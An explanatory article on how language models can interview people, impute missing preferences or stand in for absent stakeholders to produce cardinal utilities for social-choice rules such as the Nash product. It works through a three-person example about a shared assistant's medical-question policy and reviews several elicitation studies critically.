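# Using language models to find out or estimate how much people care, for collective decisions

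## Why collective decisions need numbers, and where language models come in

A collective decision, such as a town's budget or the rules that shared software follows, is a single choice that binds several people who may want different things. Its stakeholders are the people or groups whom it affects and whose preferences should count. Social choice theory, a field between economics and computer science, studies aggregation rules, the procedures that turn those preferences into a decision. Many familiar rules need only a vote or a ranking, but others need a number for how much each person cares about each option, and people rarely supply such numbers.

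These numbers could come from language models, which are programs that are trained on large amounts of text and can hold a written conversation. A model can interview people and turn their answers into numbers. It can also predict their views on options they never considered, or answer in place of someone who is absent.

### Rankings and cardinal utilities

A ranking shows which options someone prefers, but not by how much. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), someone ranks three holiday destinations, with Cardiff above Bangkok and Bangkok above Amsterdam. They may find Bangkok almost as good as Cardiff or barely better than Amsterdam, and the ranking is the same either way. A cardinal utility is a number for how good an option is for someone. The order of these numbers gives the ranking, and the size of the gaps between them shows preference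 intensity, which is how much more the person wants one option than another.

*Distortion in Social Choice Problems* (Anshelevich, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues, 2021) gives a small example of what a group can lose by using only rankings. Half the group prefers option a and half prefers option b, so the rankings give no reason to choose one over the other. Suppose the group chooses a. The supporters of a may be nearly indifferent, with a utility of about 1/2 for each option, while the other half values b at 1 and a at 0. The average utility is then about 1/4 for a and 3/4 for b, so the group gets about a third of the welfare it could have had.

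The worst case of this loss is called distortion. It is the largest possible ratio, over all utilities that fit the rankings, of the best option's total utility to the chosen option's. *Distortion in Online Voting* (2026) restates that, without further assumptions about where utilities come from, distortion grows at least with the square of the number of options for any rule that uses only rankings and no randomness. Distortion is lower if a voter's dislike of a candidate is the distance between their opinions. With two candidates, the best worst-case ratio is then 3, and *Awareness of Voter Passion Greatly Improves the Distortion of Metric Social Choice* (2019) shows that one extra bit from each voter about strength of preference lowers it to 1.83. Exact strengths lower it only a little further, to about 1.41, so rough numbers can be well worth having, at least in that model.

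Frank Ramsey in 1926, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, proposed using chance to measure the gaps. An interviewer could offer the traveller a choice between Bangkok for certain and a lottery that yields Cardiff with some probability and Amsterdam otherwise, then vary the probability until the traveller has no preference between the two. If that happens at 3/4, Bangkok lies three quarters of the way up from Amsterdam to Cardiff, so its utility is 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1. In general, a lottery question asks what chance of getting the best option, and otherwise the worst, a person would find just as good as getting a given option for certain. That chance is the option's utility. The method assumes that people value a lottery at the average value of its prizes, weighted by their chances.

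The answers can't be used to compare how much different people care. Two travellers may both say 3/4 although the choice of city matters enormously to one and hardly at all to the other. The zero and the unit of each person's scale are conventions. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, putting Amsterdam at 1 and Cardiff at 5 would move Bangkok from 3/4 to 4 without changing anything about the traveller.

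### Three people and one assistant

Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe share an AI assistant and must agree on a rule for how it handles medical questions. The assistant can refuse to answer, give general information, or give advice tailored to whoever is asking. If the three cannot agree, they get no assistant, and this outcome is called the disagreement point. All three like it less than any of the rules, so it counts as 0 for everyone, and each person's favourite rule counts as 1.

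An organiser could find the remaining utilities by asking people to compare a certain outcome with a lottery. Ana's favourite rule is refusal. She is indifferent between general information for certain and a lottery with a 50% chance of refusal and a 50% chance of no assistant, so general information has a utility of 0.5 for her. For tailored advice, she is indifferent when the chance of refusal is 25%, so its utility is 0.25. The table shows everyone's true utilities, which an organiser would not normally know.

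| Rule for medical questions | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Sum | Nash product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 1 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 1.7 | 0.12 |
| General information | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1.8 | 0.21 |
| Tailored advice | 0.25 | 1 | 1 | 2.25 | 0.25 |

The utilitarian sum adds up everyone's utilities. The Nash product multiplies everyone's utility gains over the disagreement point, and the Nash rule picks the option with the largest product. Tailored advice wins here on both measures, but they don't always rank options the same way. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) compares an option worth 2 to everybody with one worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the other half. The sums are equal, but the product is larger for the first option (for two people, 4 against 3).

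Neither calculation can be done from rankings alone. If Ana ranked the options in the same order but valued general information at 0.9 and tailored advice at only 0.05, general information would now win on the sum, by 2.2 to 2.05, and by a wide margin on the product. Ballots that record only the order of preferences would be the same in both cases.

The product goes back to the mathematician John Nash, whose paper *The Bargaining Problem* (1950) considered two people who could both gain by cooperating, and gave each a utility of zero if they didn't. Nash then set conditions for a reasonable bargain. No other available bargain should be one that both would prefer. If the two would choose a certain bargain from a large set, they should still choose it when some of the others are removed. If their situations are symmetrical, they should gain equally. Provided that the two can also agree to draw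 lots between bargains, only the bargain with the largest product of gains meets all these conditions. Kaneko and Nakamura later extended the idea from two bargainers to a whole society, and Moore, Choi and Levine (2024), in *Intuitions of Compromise*, credit them with the Nash social welfare function.

What recommends the product for use with lottery questions is that it does not require comparisons between people. Double all of Ana's numbers and the three products double too, so tailored advice still wins. The sums become 2.7, 2.3 and 2.5, and refusal wins. To add up lottery answers, an organiser therefore has to assume something further, for instance that everyone's favourite counts the same. *A Vision for Trustworthy, Fair, and Efficient Socio-Technical Control using Karma Economies* (2025) cites a stronger result: if utilities are comparable within each person but not between people,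 the Nash product is the only welfare measure that meets two standard conditions on aggregation. The sum also rewards anyone who simply names a large number, a weakness that *Nash Welfare in Additively Separable Hedonic Games* (2026) contrasts with the product's immunity to rescaling. (Other kinds of misreporting can still pay under the Nash rule.)

However, if Ana has a chronic illness and far more at stake than the others, that difference of scale doesn't affect the product either. Someone who thinks it should count has a reason to prefer the sum, but then needs a way to compare Ana with Ben, which lottery questions don't provide.

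Moore and colleagues tested whether the product matches ordinary ideas of a fair compromise by asking US adults to choose the best compromise among three proposals affecting three equal groups. When the product and the sum favoured different proposals, participants who saw numbers but no charts chose the product's (Nash) answer 116 times out of 216 and the sum's answer 37 times. GPT-4, since superseded, also tended to choose the Nash answer. But in the study's simpler scenarios it mostly did no better than chance at picking the proposal that both rules favour, so this tendency is weak evidence that it weighed compromises as people do.

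### How small an error changes the decision

Suppose an interviewer records Ana's utility for tailored advice as 0.20 when it is really 0.25. The product for tailored advice falls to 0.20, below the 0.21 for general information, and the group adopts a different rule. The same error in Ben's utility would have left the product at about 0.24 and the decision unchanged. An error changes the product by the same percentage as it changes the utility, so an error of a given size matters most for the people who stand to gain least, whose utilities are lowest. The sum is less sensitive to errors in this example, since tailored advice would win even if Ana's utility for it were zero.

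Several smaller errors can together do the same harm. If Ana's number for tailored advice is 0.02 too low and each person's number for general information is 0.02 too high, the products are 0.230 for tailored advice and 0.232 for general information, so general information wins.

The zero point must be set as carefully as the numbers above it. The bad prize in the lottery should be "no assistant". If an interviewer instead uses the person's least favourite of the three rules, tailored advice scores 0 for Ana, and refusal scores 0 for Ben and Chloe. The products for both rules are then 0, and general information wins only because nobody ranks it last.

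### Why people seldom supply the numbers

Social choice theorists mostly ask people for rankings, which Anshelevich and colleagues attribute mainly to the mental effort of giving numbers. People can manage to compare two options, but assigning a utility to every option is hard, and they may not even know their own utilities. *Utilitarian Distortion with Predictions* (2025) describes eliciting cardinal values as inherently error-prone and proposes treating the results as predictions.

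Health economists have long used the lottery question, which they call the "standard gamble". YHEC's *Standard gamble* (2016), a reference entry from a health economics consultancy, describes it as a choice between some years in a given state of health and a gamble between full health for the same period and immediate death. The abstract of Van Osch and Stiggelbout's *The construction of standard gamble utilities* (2008) calls it the gold standard for measuring utility, but also lists biases that affect it, including people's tendency to misweigh probabilities and dread losses. When Brazier and Dolan compared versions of the question in *Evidence of preference construction in a comparison of variants* (2005), respondents' own explanations suggested that the way they were asked had influenced their answers. If so, the interview partly creates the number, and Ana may have no exact figure in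 her head for a better interviewer to uncover.

One way to ask people for less is to add a few numerical questions to an ordinary ranking, as *Peeking Behind the Ordinal Curtain* (2019) does. This is much less demanding than asking for a complete set of utilities. Halpern and colleagues report a similar result for the pairwise comparisons developers use to train language models. With one comparison per person, an indifferent population looks the same as one split evenly between strong opposing preferences, but two per person can be enough to recover the whole spread of preferences if certain assumptions about their structure hold.

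Another response is to let people explain their preferences in words. Ana may have no idea what her 0.25 is, but still be able to explain that she distrusts medical advice from software and could accept the kind of general advice found in a leaflet. Someone then has to turn that explanation into numbers. This was slow work for human analysts, which is why language models are interesting here. Researchers have begun to test how well models turn written descriptions of people's tastes into utilities.

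### Three jobs for a language model

Eliciting a preference means getting it from the person's own answers. Ana, for example, talks to an interviewer model, a language model that asks questions and follows up on her answers. She can look at the resulting number and object to it.

To impute a preference is to predict one that the person did not state. Suppose Ben explains why he wants tailored advice and why refusal would annoy him, but leaves before anyone brings up general information. A model estimates the missing number, 0.6, from the rest of what he said. Ben can correct the estimate only if someone goes back to him.

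Chloe took no part, so her numbers come from a stand-in, a language model prompted or trained to answer as an absent stakeholder would. The stand-in may draw on things she wrote or chose in the past, or it may have only a persona prompt, an instruction to answer as a person of a given age, job or party, for example. Chloe may never learn that a model answered for her, so the organiser cannot count on her to catch a mistake.

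In practice, these categories overlap. An interviewer model that asks Ana two questions and then reports utilities for ten options has elicited very little and imputed the rest. Calling a system an interview is therefore a poor guide to where its numbers came from, and it is worth checking whether the person gave each number.

### The order of the work

Someone who sets out to make a decision this way would meet the following tasks, roughly in this order.

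1. Settle the frame: the options, the stakeholders, the aggregation rule and what happens if there is no agreement. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, who apply social choice to the control of AI systems, count everyone affected as a stakeholder, including the public at large. They add that some groups may deserve more weight than others and that this question itself calls for a democratic answer.
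2. Interview the people who are present, which means deciding what the model should ask and when it should stop.
3. Convert their answers into utilities, with the same zero and the same top for everyone.
4. Predict the numbers that participants left out, and mark them as predictions.
5. Decide whether absent stakeholders should have stand-ins, and whether there is a personal record to build them on or only a description.
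6. Look for ways in which the process itself has bent the numbers. The interviewer may have shifted what people want, and people may have exaggerated.
7. Check the numbers against something outside the model. One test uses held-out choices, real choices by the person that the organiser kept from the model. Another is test-retest agreement, how often people give the same answer when someone asks them again later; it sets a practical ceiling for any prediction of their answers.
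8. Apply the rule, then apply it again with the numbers moved by as much as the checks suggest they could be wrong. If the winner changes, as it does when Ana's 0.25 becomes 0.20, go back to Ana before announcing anything.

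## Designing the interview: what the model should ask, and when to stop

Once an organiser has settled the options and the disagreement point, someone has to decide what the interviewer model will ask Ana. The simplest plan is a fixed list of questions, asked in the same order for everybody. The answers are easy to compare, but the list covers only what its author thought of, and Ana's distrust of medical software might never come up. In an adaptive interview, the model chooses its questions based on earlier answers, which makes people's answers somewhat harder to compare.

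### Fixed questions with adaptive follow-ups

A compromise is to keep the fixed questions and let the model follow up on the answers. Barari, Angbazo and colleagues (2025) tested this in *AI-Assisted Conversational Interviewing* at NORC, a survey research organisation at the University of Chicago. They randomly assigned 1,800 US adults to three versions of a web survey about national problems, the economy, news sources and jobs. The first version had no follow-ups. In the second, a language model sorted each open answer into a category and asked the respondent to confirm it. In the third, the model asked for more detail or a more relevant answer, at most once per question.

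Requests for detail made answers to the two opinion questions more specific and drew out more reasons. However, most of the added words also appeared in other respondents' answers, so the longer answers may have added few new ideas to the sample as a whole. The average interview took six minutes instead of three. The first follow-up made people 2–3% more likely to drop out, and those who finished gave worse ratings for ease, frustration and satisfaction, by less than 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. The true difference in ratings is probably a little larger, because the people who disliked the survey most may have left before rating it.

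When asked to confirm the categories that the model proposed, respondents said yes to 92–96% of them, depending on the question, while human coders agreed with only 61–91%. Barari and colleagues attribute the gap to acquiescence, people's tendency to say yes whatever the question. Coders can misread people too, but respondents chose "none of the above" less than 5% of the time, while coders applied it to 10–40% of answers. So if the model tells Ana that it has put general information at 0.5 and asks whether that is right, her yes is weak evidence that it is.

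Wuttke, Lang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Conversational Interviewing*, gave the model more freedom. It had a guide with core questions about migration policy and improvised the rest. The 571 respondents in Germany whose interviews they analysed also filled in a standard questionnaire. Supporters of two parties, the SPD and the FDP, held fairly similar positions on restricting immigration, but social cohesion made up 19% of what SPD supporters talked about and 9% of what FDP supporters talked about. Wuttke and colleagues still consider standard questions indispensable for measuring how strongly people hold a position. An interview meant to produce utilities probably needs both open conversation, to find out what matters to Ana, and standard questions, to find out how much it matters.

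### GATE: letting the model choose every question

*Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2025) describes generative active task elicitation (GATE), a method in which the model writes all the questions.

1. The organiser describes what the model should find out, for example when a person thinks it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread.
2. A language model, GPT-4 in the main experiments, receives this description and the transcript so far. Its instructions are to write the most informative next question, to cover new ground, and to keep the question short and free of jargon.
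3. The person answers in their own words. The model then writes another question, and this continues for five minutes.
4. The person judges a set of test cases that played no part in the interview.
5. A language model reads the transcript and gives a probability that the person said yes to each case.

Li and colleagues compared three types of question. Some participants got open questions, such as what their hobbies were and why they enjoyed them. Some got yes-or-no questions about their general tastes. Others judged invented cases, such as whether they would want to read a particular article. The researchers had also tried free conversation, but the model tended to repeat itself or stray from the task.

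In the three test domains, participants said which of 16 online articles they would like to read, in which of 28 situations stealing bread was acceptable, and which of 54 strings looked like valid email addresses. The score for each prediction was the probability the model had given to the person's actual answer. If it gave an 80% chance of a yes, it scored 0.8 when the person said yes and 0.2 when they said no. Li and colleagues measured, minute by minute, how far the average score rose above its level before the interview, and took the area under that curve, which rewards methods that learn quickly.

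For comparison, other participants spent up to five minutes writing a description of their preferences, which the model used as its prompt. In the article domain, two more groups labelled real articles as interesting or not. One group saw a random selection, and the other saw articles drawn in turn from 15 clusters to cover a wide range. The study had 388 participants, roughly 20 to 30 for each method in each domain.

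Open questions led to significantly better predictions than user-written prompts for both articles and email addresses, and they beat both ways of choosing articles to label. In the bread domain, they only did as well as the written prompts. Participants found the interviews no more demanding than writing a description, and often less demanding. When Li and colleagues looked only at accuracy after the full five minutes, the advantage was not always statistically significant. Much of the benefit therefore seems to be speed, and Li and colleagues suggest that further questions may not be worthwhile after a certain point.

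GATE's score is limited for collective decisions because it tests predictions of yes-or-no answers. A model could be 95% sure that Ana would accept general information without knowing whether she would welcome it or barely tolerate it.

### General principles and concrete cases

Open questions did well in GATE, but people found it easier to answer yes-or-no questions or judge examples. The type of question also affects the kind of error an interview produces, because people often state general rules that they don't follow. One GATE participant wrote that an email address should end in .com or co.uk, then accepted one that ended in .edu. For email addresses, predictions based on the written descriptions were slightly worse than predictions made with no information about the person, though this may be chance. People also overestimated how much their descriptions covered. Those who wrote about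 their taste in articles rated their coverage 5.3 out of 7 before seeing the test cases and 3.9 afterward.

Ana might say that software should never give medical advice, but hesitate when the interviewer describes someone with chest pain who asks whether to call an ambulance. It makes sense to ask for her principle first and then try it on a few cases.

An adaptive interviewer can also get stuck on one topic. When Li and colleagues ran GATE with Mixtral, an open model, one participant mentioned a love of post-apocalyptic fiction and got more than ten further questions about it, even though the model's instructions were to prefer breadth to depth. When the participant asked to talk about running instead, the model next asked how running might build resilience in a post-apocalyptic world. An organiser would do better to give the model a list of topics that every interview must cover, and check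 the transcripts against it.

### Methods for choosing the next question

GATE prompts the model for the most informative question but doesn't calculate which question that is. The 2023 version of *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* proposed adding explicit measures of uncertainty. Handa, Gal and colleagues (2024) did this in *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models*, using a system called OPEN that divides the work between a language model and a statistical model.

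The language model lists ten features that might matter, such as whether an article discusses science, and ranks them by likely importance. The statistical model represents a person's preferences as a weight on each feature and starts with a wide range of possible weights. It then searches for the most informative comparison between two options, each with two of the features. The language model turns this comparison into an ordinary question with examples, and the statistical model updates the weights after the person answers.

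"Most informative" has an exact meaning here:

expected information gain = uncertainty now − average uncertainty after the answer

Suppose Ana is cautious either because she fears mistakes or because she doesn't want software involved in medicine at all. If the two explanations are equally likely, there is one bit of uncertainty. The interviewer would learn nothing about which is right by asking whether medical answers should be accurate, because she would say yes in both cases. The interviewer could instead ask whether she would accept answers that a doctor had checked. If she would say yes with a 90% chance under the first explanation and a 10% chance under the second, her answer removes about 0.53 bits of uncertainty on average.

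Handa and colleagues tested OPEN with about 40 people per method, who each answered questions for five minutes and then chose between the articles in 15 pairs from the New York Times. OPEN's comparisons led to better predictions than those a language model chose without the calculation. Given the same answers, the statistical model also predicted choices better than a language model did. The complete system beat the methods that relied on prompting alone, but open questions still far outperformed pairwise ones in part of the study. These results are a reason to calculate which trade-off to ask about, but not to drop open questions.

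In *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models*, Montazeralghaem, Boutilier and colleagues (2025) instead trained a model to ask general questions before specific ones. They took written profiles of people's taste in films and removed one piece of information at a time, starting with the most specific. They then trained the model to ask the question that would restore each missing piece. The trained model recovered the profiles better, but its interviewees were language models answering from those same profiles. Li and colleagues had found that results from simulated participants predicted which methods would work best with real people for articles and email addresses, but not for moral judgments. Ana's views on medical advice may be closer to moral judgments.

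Different language models also tend to seek different information, and *On Open-Ended Information Seeking for Information Elicitation Agents* (2026) studies in simulation how this shapes a sequence of questions. Wuttke and colleagues wrote their interview instructions for GPT-4o. When they tried the newer GPT-5 in pre-tests, it lost focus and asked so many follow-ups that the interviews became far too long, so they went back to GPT-4o. An organiser who changes the model needs to pilot the interview again.

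### Speaking or typing

*Vocal vs. typed responses in AI-Moderated Interviews* (Valli, 2026) compared 252 interviews in which people spoke, typed or could do either. Spoken answers had 236% more words, but researchers assigned them only 28% more themes, so most of the extra speech elaborated on the same points. Participants rated the formats about equally, though 55% would rather type, for comfort and privacy.

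Wuttke and colleagues also randomly assigned people to voice, chat or a free choice. Speakers produced about twice as many words as typists, 609 against 300 on average. But dropouts were concentrated among people who had to use voice, and most of those with a choice picked chat. Typed answers had their own weakness, since they grew shorter after about the tenth exchange. (The voice and chat systems used different language models, so the comparison isn't purely one of speech and typing.)

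Both experiments support letting people choose between typing and speaking. Typing probably helps with lottery questions, because Ana can keep the numbers in front of her while she thinks. In Wuttke and colleagues' pre-tests, some people felt that the voice interviewer interrupted them while they were still working out an answer.

### When to stop asking and start guessing

Every interview leaves something out, and the model has to guess the rest. Park, Donahue and Raghavan, in *When to Ask a Question*, set out a mathematical model of this trade-off. Each person has *n* yes-or-no preferences. The interviewer asks about *k* of them and guesses the others, getting *B* wrong. The person's utility is

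U = n − k − B

so a question costs the person as much as one wrong guess. People belong to one of two groups with opposite tastes, and each person departs from their group's pattern on any given point with probability *p*. The interviewer knows how large the groups are but not who belongs to which.

Suppose there are ten preferences, *p* is 10%, and the groups are equally large. Guessing without asking anything gets half the preferences right, for an average utility of 5. A single question usually reveals the person's group and raises the average to about 7.4. A second question lowers it to about 6.6, because being certain of one more preference adds less utility than asking the question takes away. The remaining guesses become no more accurate on average, since an answer that conflicts with the first leaves the interviewer as unsure of the group as at the start. When *p* is close to 50%,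 one preference reveals almost nothing about the others, so it is best to ask no questions.

Now suppose that 90% of people are in one group. If the interviewer asks nothing and guesses that everybody has the majority's tastes, the average utility is 8.2. Asking one question would lower it to about 7.4, so an interviewer that maximises the average asks nothing. Its guesses are right on about nine points out of ten for people in the majority and on about one in ten for everyone else. Guessing favours common tastes because a question burdens everybody but mostly benefits the minority.

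In a collective decision, such guesses also give the majority extra weight by attributing its view to people who don't hold it. Park and colleagues show that giving more weight to the worst-off can justify more questions. They tested this on 5,000 people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi, treating each person's top two as liked and counting each question as a burden equal to 0.3 wrong guesses. Four questions gave the highest average utility. A strong aversion to inequality raised the best number to nine, and a still stronger one raised it to all ten. But in the theoretical model, where questions are more burdensome, extreme aversion to inequality eventually brings the best number back to zero. The model also assumes that questions are equally burdensome for everyone and that the interviewer knows how common each taste is, which an organiser may not know.

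*VISTA* (Xu, Adams and colleagues, 2026) describes a practical stopping rule. The system estimates a person's values from the answers so far, then picks the question it expects to be most informative about the answers it needs to predict. It stops when the best remaining question is expected to provide less than a set fraction of the information expected from the best first question. Xu and colleagues tested this on the recorded answers of US and British participants in the World Values Survey, a long questionnaire about subjects such as religion and politics. The system stopped after 6% of the questions and kept 94% of the improvement in prediction that a person's full set of answers would have given. Standard adaptive testing kept at most 42%.

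That saves many questions, but an average like this can hide poor guesses about people with unusual combinations of views. Xu and colleagues also split the survey's rating scales at the midpoint, so "strongly agree" and "agree" became the same answer. Their result therefore shows how few questions it takes to predict which side people are on, and an interview about how strongly they feel may need more.

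### An interview with Ana

Suppose the organiser has already interviewed Ben and Chloe, and Ana chooses to type her answers. The model begins by asking what could go well or badly if the shared assistant answered medical questions. Ana writes that she distrusts medical advice from software but would tolerate the kind of information found in a leaflet.

The model then asks Ana to consider someone who wants to know late at night whether they can take two medicines together. The assistant could decline to answer, explain in general which medicines clash, or check that person's prescriptions and tell them what to do. Ana would rather it declined, but prefers the general explanation if it has to answer. The model asks whether she would rather have no assistant than one that gives tailored advice. She says no, because she uses it for plenty of other things. An opinion survey might stop there, with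 all four outcomes ranked.

The fourth question is whether Ana would be bothered more by a change from refusal to general information or by a change from general information to tailored advice. She says the first, because her main objection is to the assistant discussing medicine at all.

The model then asks Ana lottery questions. It first asks her to imagine choosing between general information for certain and a draw from 100 tickets. With 70 of the tickets the assistant refuses medical questions, as she wants, and with the other 30 the group gets no assistant. Ana would draw a ticket. With only 30 winning tickets she would take general information, and with 50 she can't decide, so her utility for general information is 0.5.

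The model can now work out which answer about tailored advice would change the decision. Ana's utility of 0.5 for general information gives that option a Nash product of 0.21. Ben and Chloe both value tailored advice at 1, so its Nash product equals Ana's utility for it, and tailored advice beats general information if she values it above 0.21. The model asks her to choose between tailored advice and a draw with 40 winning tickets, and she prefers the draw. With 21 winning tickets she prefers tailored advice, and with 25 she can't decide.

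Ana's utilities fall by 0.5 between refusal and general information and by 0.25 between general information and tailored advice, which fits what she said about the gaps. If she had put general information at 0.9 and tailored advice at 0.05, the model should have shown her the conflict and let her change whichever answer seemed wrong. The interview has taken ten questions, and people in the German study began typing shorter answers after about that many. If the organiser can ask her one more question on another day, it should be the one with 21 winning tickets.

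## Turning what people say into numbers

Ana answered her lottery questions herself. Few people would do that for fifty options, so a language model often has to estimate how much they care from a sentence or a paragraph. Suppose Ana had left before the draws and had said only "I could live with it, but I'd rather not" about tailored advice.

Her words, taken literally, give only a range for the utility of tailored advice to her. If "live with it" means that she prefers tailored advice to no assistant, the utility is above 0. If "rather not" means that she prefers refusal to tailored advice, it is below 1. Any more exact number is a guess about how she uses words and what she stands to lose.

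### Four ways to make the guess

The simplest way is to ask the model for a score from 0 to 1. Ana's sentence sounds mildly negative, so a model that treats 0.5 as neutral might give it 0.35. Ben and Chloe both value tailored advice at 1, so its Nash product would also be 0.35, and it would win easily. But another model might interpret the sentence as a polite no and give it 0.2, and general information would win by 0.21 to 0.20. This score measures how favourable the words sound. Zero probably means strong opposition, but the group needs it to mean having no assistant.

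The model could instead answer a lottery question on Ana's behalf. Its prompt would contain her words and the two prizes, refusal and no assistant, which fix both ends of the scale. The answer depends on how much Ana would miss the assistant, which she hasn't said. Her utility for tailored advice might be 0.4 if she relies on the assistant, since she would then gamble with it only at good odds. It might be closer to 0.1 if she hardly uses it. The model also has to guess her attitude to risk, which she hasn't mentioned. If its answers range from 0.1 to 0.4 depending on what it assumes about Ana, her sentence isn't enough to choose between the rules, because the result changes at 0.21, so someone has to go back and ask her.

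A third way is to have the model make only comparisons. It reads Ana's words and picks the option she would prefer from a pair, many times over, and a statistical model finds the utilities that fit these picks best. A common formula for this is

chance of picking x over y = Φ((u(x) − u(y)) / σ)

where *u* is utility, σ measures how erratic the picks are, and Φ is a standard function that turns a gap of zero into a 50% chance, a gap of one σ into 84% and a gap of two σ into 98%. Suppose the model picks tailored advice over no assistant 84% of the time, general information over tailored advice 84% of the time, and refusal over general information 98% of the time. The gaps are then one, one and two σ. With no assistant at 0 and refusal at 1, tailored advice comes out at 0.25 and general information at 0.5.

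This works only if the model's choices are less consistent when Ana cares less. Almost everyone would pick $11 over $10 every time, although the difference is tiny, and a model may be just as consistent about small preferences. Its choices may also vary because her words were vague. *LISTEN to Your Preferences* describes two algorithms that don't derive a scale from comparisons, for experts choosing from large sets of technical solutions. In one, a model refines a utility formula based on the expert's stated priorities. In the other, it picks winners from small batches, as in a tournament. The tournament produces a choice but no utilities, so it wouldn't be enough for the Nash rule.

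In *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026) used comparisons to estimate how much people value features of a life, such as income and longevity. They showed pairs of life stories to GPT-5.4 and to a broadly representative sample of Americans, and asked which life each would prefer. The model's valuations of several features were similar to people's, and its choices predicted a person's choice better than another person's did. This is weaker evidence about individuals than it seems, because a model can do well on this test by always picking what most people prefer, which won't reveal where Ana differs from them. If 70% of people prefer one life, a model that always picks it agrees with a random person 70% of the time, while two random people agree only 58% of the time.

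The fourth way starts with the model's estimate, then corrects it using the person's own choices. If the model misreads Ana's sentence, the result may be a few extra questions instead of a wrong decision, but she has to be available to answer them.

### Fifty tasks and a paragraph about taste

Rusak, Manning and Horton (2025), in *AI Agents Can Enable Superior Market Designs*, tested the lottery method with 781 people on Prolific, a website for paid online studies. Each participant first described which tasks they liked and which to avoid, as if advising a friend who would pick tasks for them. They then ranked 50 tasks by preference, and could earn a bonus if their description fitted the ranking. The tasks took 5 to 45 minutes, paid $10 to $20 an hour, and ranged from memory exercises to surveys about politics. Finally, each person applied for a single task, knowing that a random draw would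 decide who got it if others applied too.

The descriptions contained information that a ranking would leave out. One participant ruled out tasks that needed a microphone or webcam, but called quick tasks that paid at least a dollar "more of a preference and not a requirement". Another avoided any task about animals after an upsetting experience. The model could apply the same description to tasks that appeared later.

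A language model read each description and answered lottery questions about the tasks for the person who wrote it. The best prize was the task the person had ranked first, and the worst was the one the model judged to fit the description least. The model sometimes returned the wrong number of utilities when given too many tasks at once, so Rusak and colleagues describe splitting them into batches of six, although the prompt they print specifies eight. Every batch used the same best and worst prizes, which put the utilities on a common scale.

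The model had everyone's favourite to work from as well as their words. It also set the bottom of the scale, and a wrong choice there would have distorted all the other numbers. An organiser who wants to use the Nash rule should set the bottom at the disagreement point rather than leave it to the model.

The model may also have answered the lottery questions without weighing any gambles. The prompt starts with an instruction to rate the tasks from 0 to 1, then defines each rating as a probability, and ends with an instruction to return only a list of numbers. Because the model saw the tasks in each batch together, a task's utility could also depend on the others in its batch. An organiser could check for this by shuffling the batches and asking again.

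### Unfinished rankings

Rusak and colleagues tested how well the numbers fitted people's tastes by comparing the order the numbers implied with each person's own ranking, leaving out the favourite. The other 49 tasks form 1,176 pairs, and two random orders would disagree on about half of them, or 588. The model's orders disagreed with people's rankings on far fewer pairs, though Rusak and colleagues saw clear room for improvement.

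The rankings were a poor yardstick, however, because most people hadn't finished them. The tasks first appeared in random order, and software recorded every move. Sorting a random list of 50 completely takes 39 moves on average, and took at least 34 in each of the 1,000 lists that Rusak and colleagues simulated. The participants' final rankings were on average only about 19 moves away from the original order. People usually brought their favourites to the top one after another, sometimes sent a few tasks to the bottom, and left much of the middle alone. Business students did much the same, to a lesser extent, when their teams ranked 31 company projects, even though the ranking helped decide which project they would work on for a semester.

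Unfinished rankings make any model look worse than it is. If someone sorts their ten favourites correctly and leaves the other 40 in random order, 780 of the 1,176 pairs are unsorted. Even a model that predicted this person's tastes perfectly would differ from the ranking on about half of those 780 pairs, or 390.

People who moved more tasks agreed more closely with the model (the correlation between moves and disagreements was −0.38), and Rusak and colleagues conclude that their comparison probably understates the model's accuracy. They may be right, but people who took more care over the ranking may also have written better descriptions. Others may have left the middle unsorted because they had no preference there, in which case the model's fine distinctions between their twentieth and thirtieth tasks would not reflect their preferences.

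### What people chose two days later

It is easier to choose between three tasks than to rank 50, so Rusak and colleagues used such choices as a second test. For every participant, they simulated two job markets of 50 people, in which each person could get at most one task and each task could go to only one person. In the crowded market, the other 49 were the people whose rankings were most similar to the participant's. In the uncrowded market, they were the people whose rankings differed most. Three procedures then assigned the tasks:

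- **Ranking:** People took turns in a random order, and each got the task they had ranked highest among those left. Economists call this random serial dictatorship.
- **Single application:** People got the one task they had applied for, or nothing if they lost the draw.
- **Model's utilities:** Everyone had the same amount of artificial money to buy chances of getting tasks, and popular tasks cost more. Someone who only slightly preferred a popular task did better to buy a good chance of a cheaper one, so the size of the gaps between utilities mattered. This is the Hylland-Zeckhauser mechanism.

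Two days after the ranking, 704 of the 781 participants returned. Rusak and colleagues randomly assigned each participant to one of their two markets, showed them the tasks they would have got there, and asked them to pick one, without saying which procedure had produced which task. Some people had only two options because their application had failed or two procedures had given the same result.

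In uncrowded markets, about 45% of people picked the task based on their single application and about 35% picked the one based on their ranking, which leaves about 20% for the model-based task. Crowding made the model-based task considerably more popular and reduced the single-application task's share to around 30%. But the ranking-based task was now the most popular, so the model-based task got at most about 35%, only slightly more than the third it would have got if people had picked at random.

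In the abstract, Rusak and colleagues claim that participants preferred the model's matches to simpler alternatives when markets were crowded. In the introduction, they claim only that people moved toward either the model-based match or the one from their rankings. Their statistics give good evidence that crowding changed people's choices. But for the crowded group alone, they print 0.017 as both the test statistic and the p-value, which can't be right, since a statistic that small would mean an almost perfectly even split.

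The model-based task could have done better against the alternative even if the model's utilities were inaccurate, because crowding made single applications more likely to fail. The procedures also differed in more than their data, so a cleaner test would have run the same procedure once with the model's numbers and once with people's own. Participants chose between tasks they would get for certain, so their choices tested the order of the utilities but not the size of the gaps between them. Rusak and colleagues could have tested the gaps by asking the participants themselves a few of the lottery questions.

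They also simulated how well off each procedure would leave people. In crowded markets, the Hylland-Zeckhauser mechanism did best, but they measured welfare with the same model-made utilities that the mechanism had used to assign the tasks. A procedure designed to maximise certain numbers will usually score well on them, whether or not they are accurate. Rusak and colleagues acknowledge this risk but reply that the model's output strongly agreed with people's top choices. However, the model had been given everyone's first choice. They also looked at where the assigned tasks stood in people's own rankings and report that the mechanism handled crowding better than the other two. That evidence is more independent, but it doesn't fit well with what people chose when they came back.

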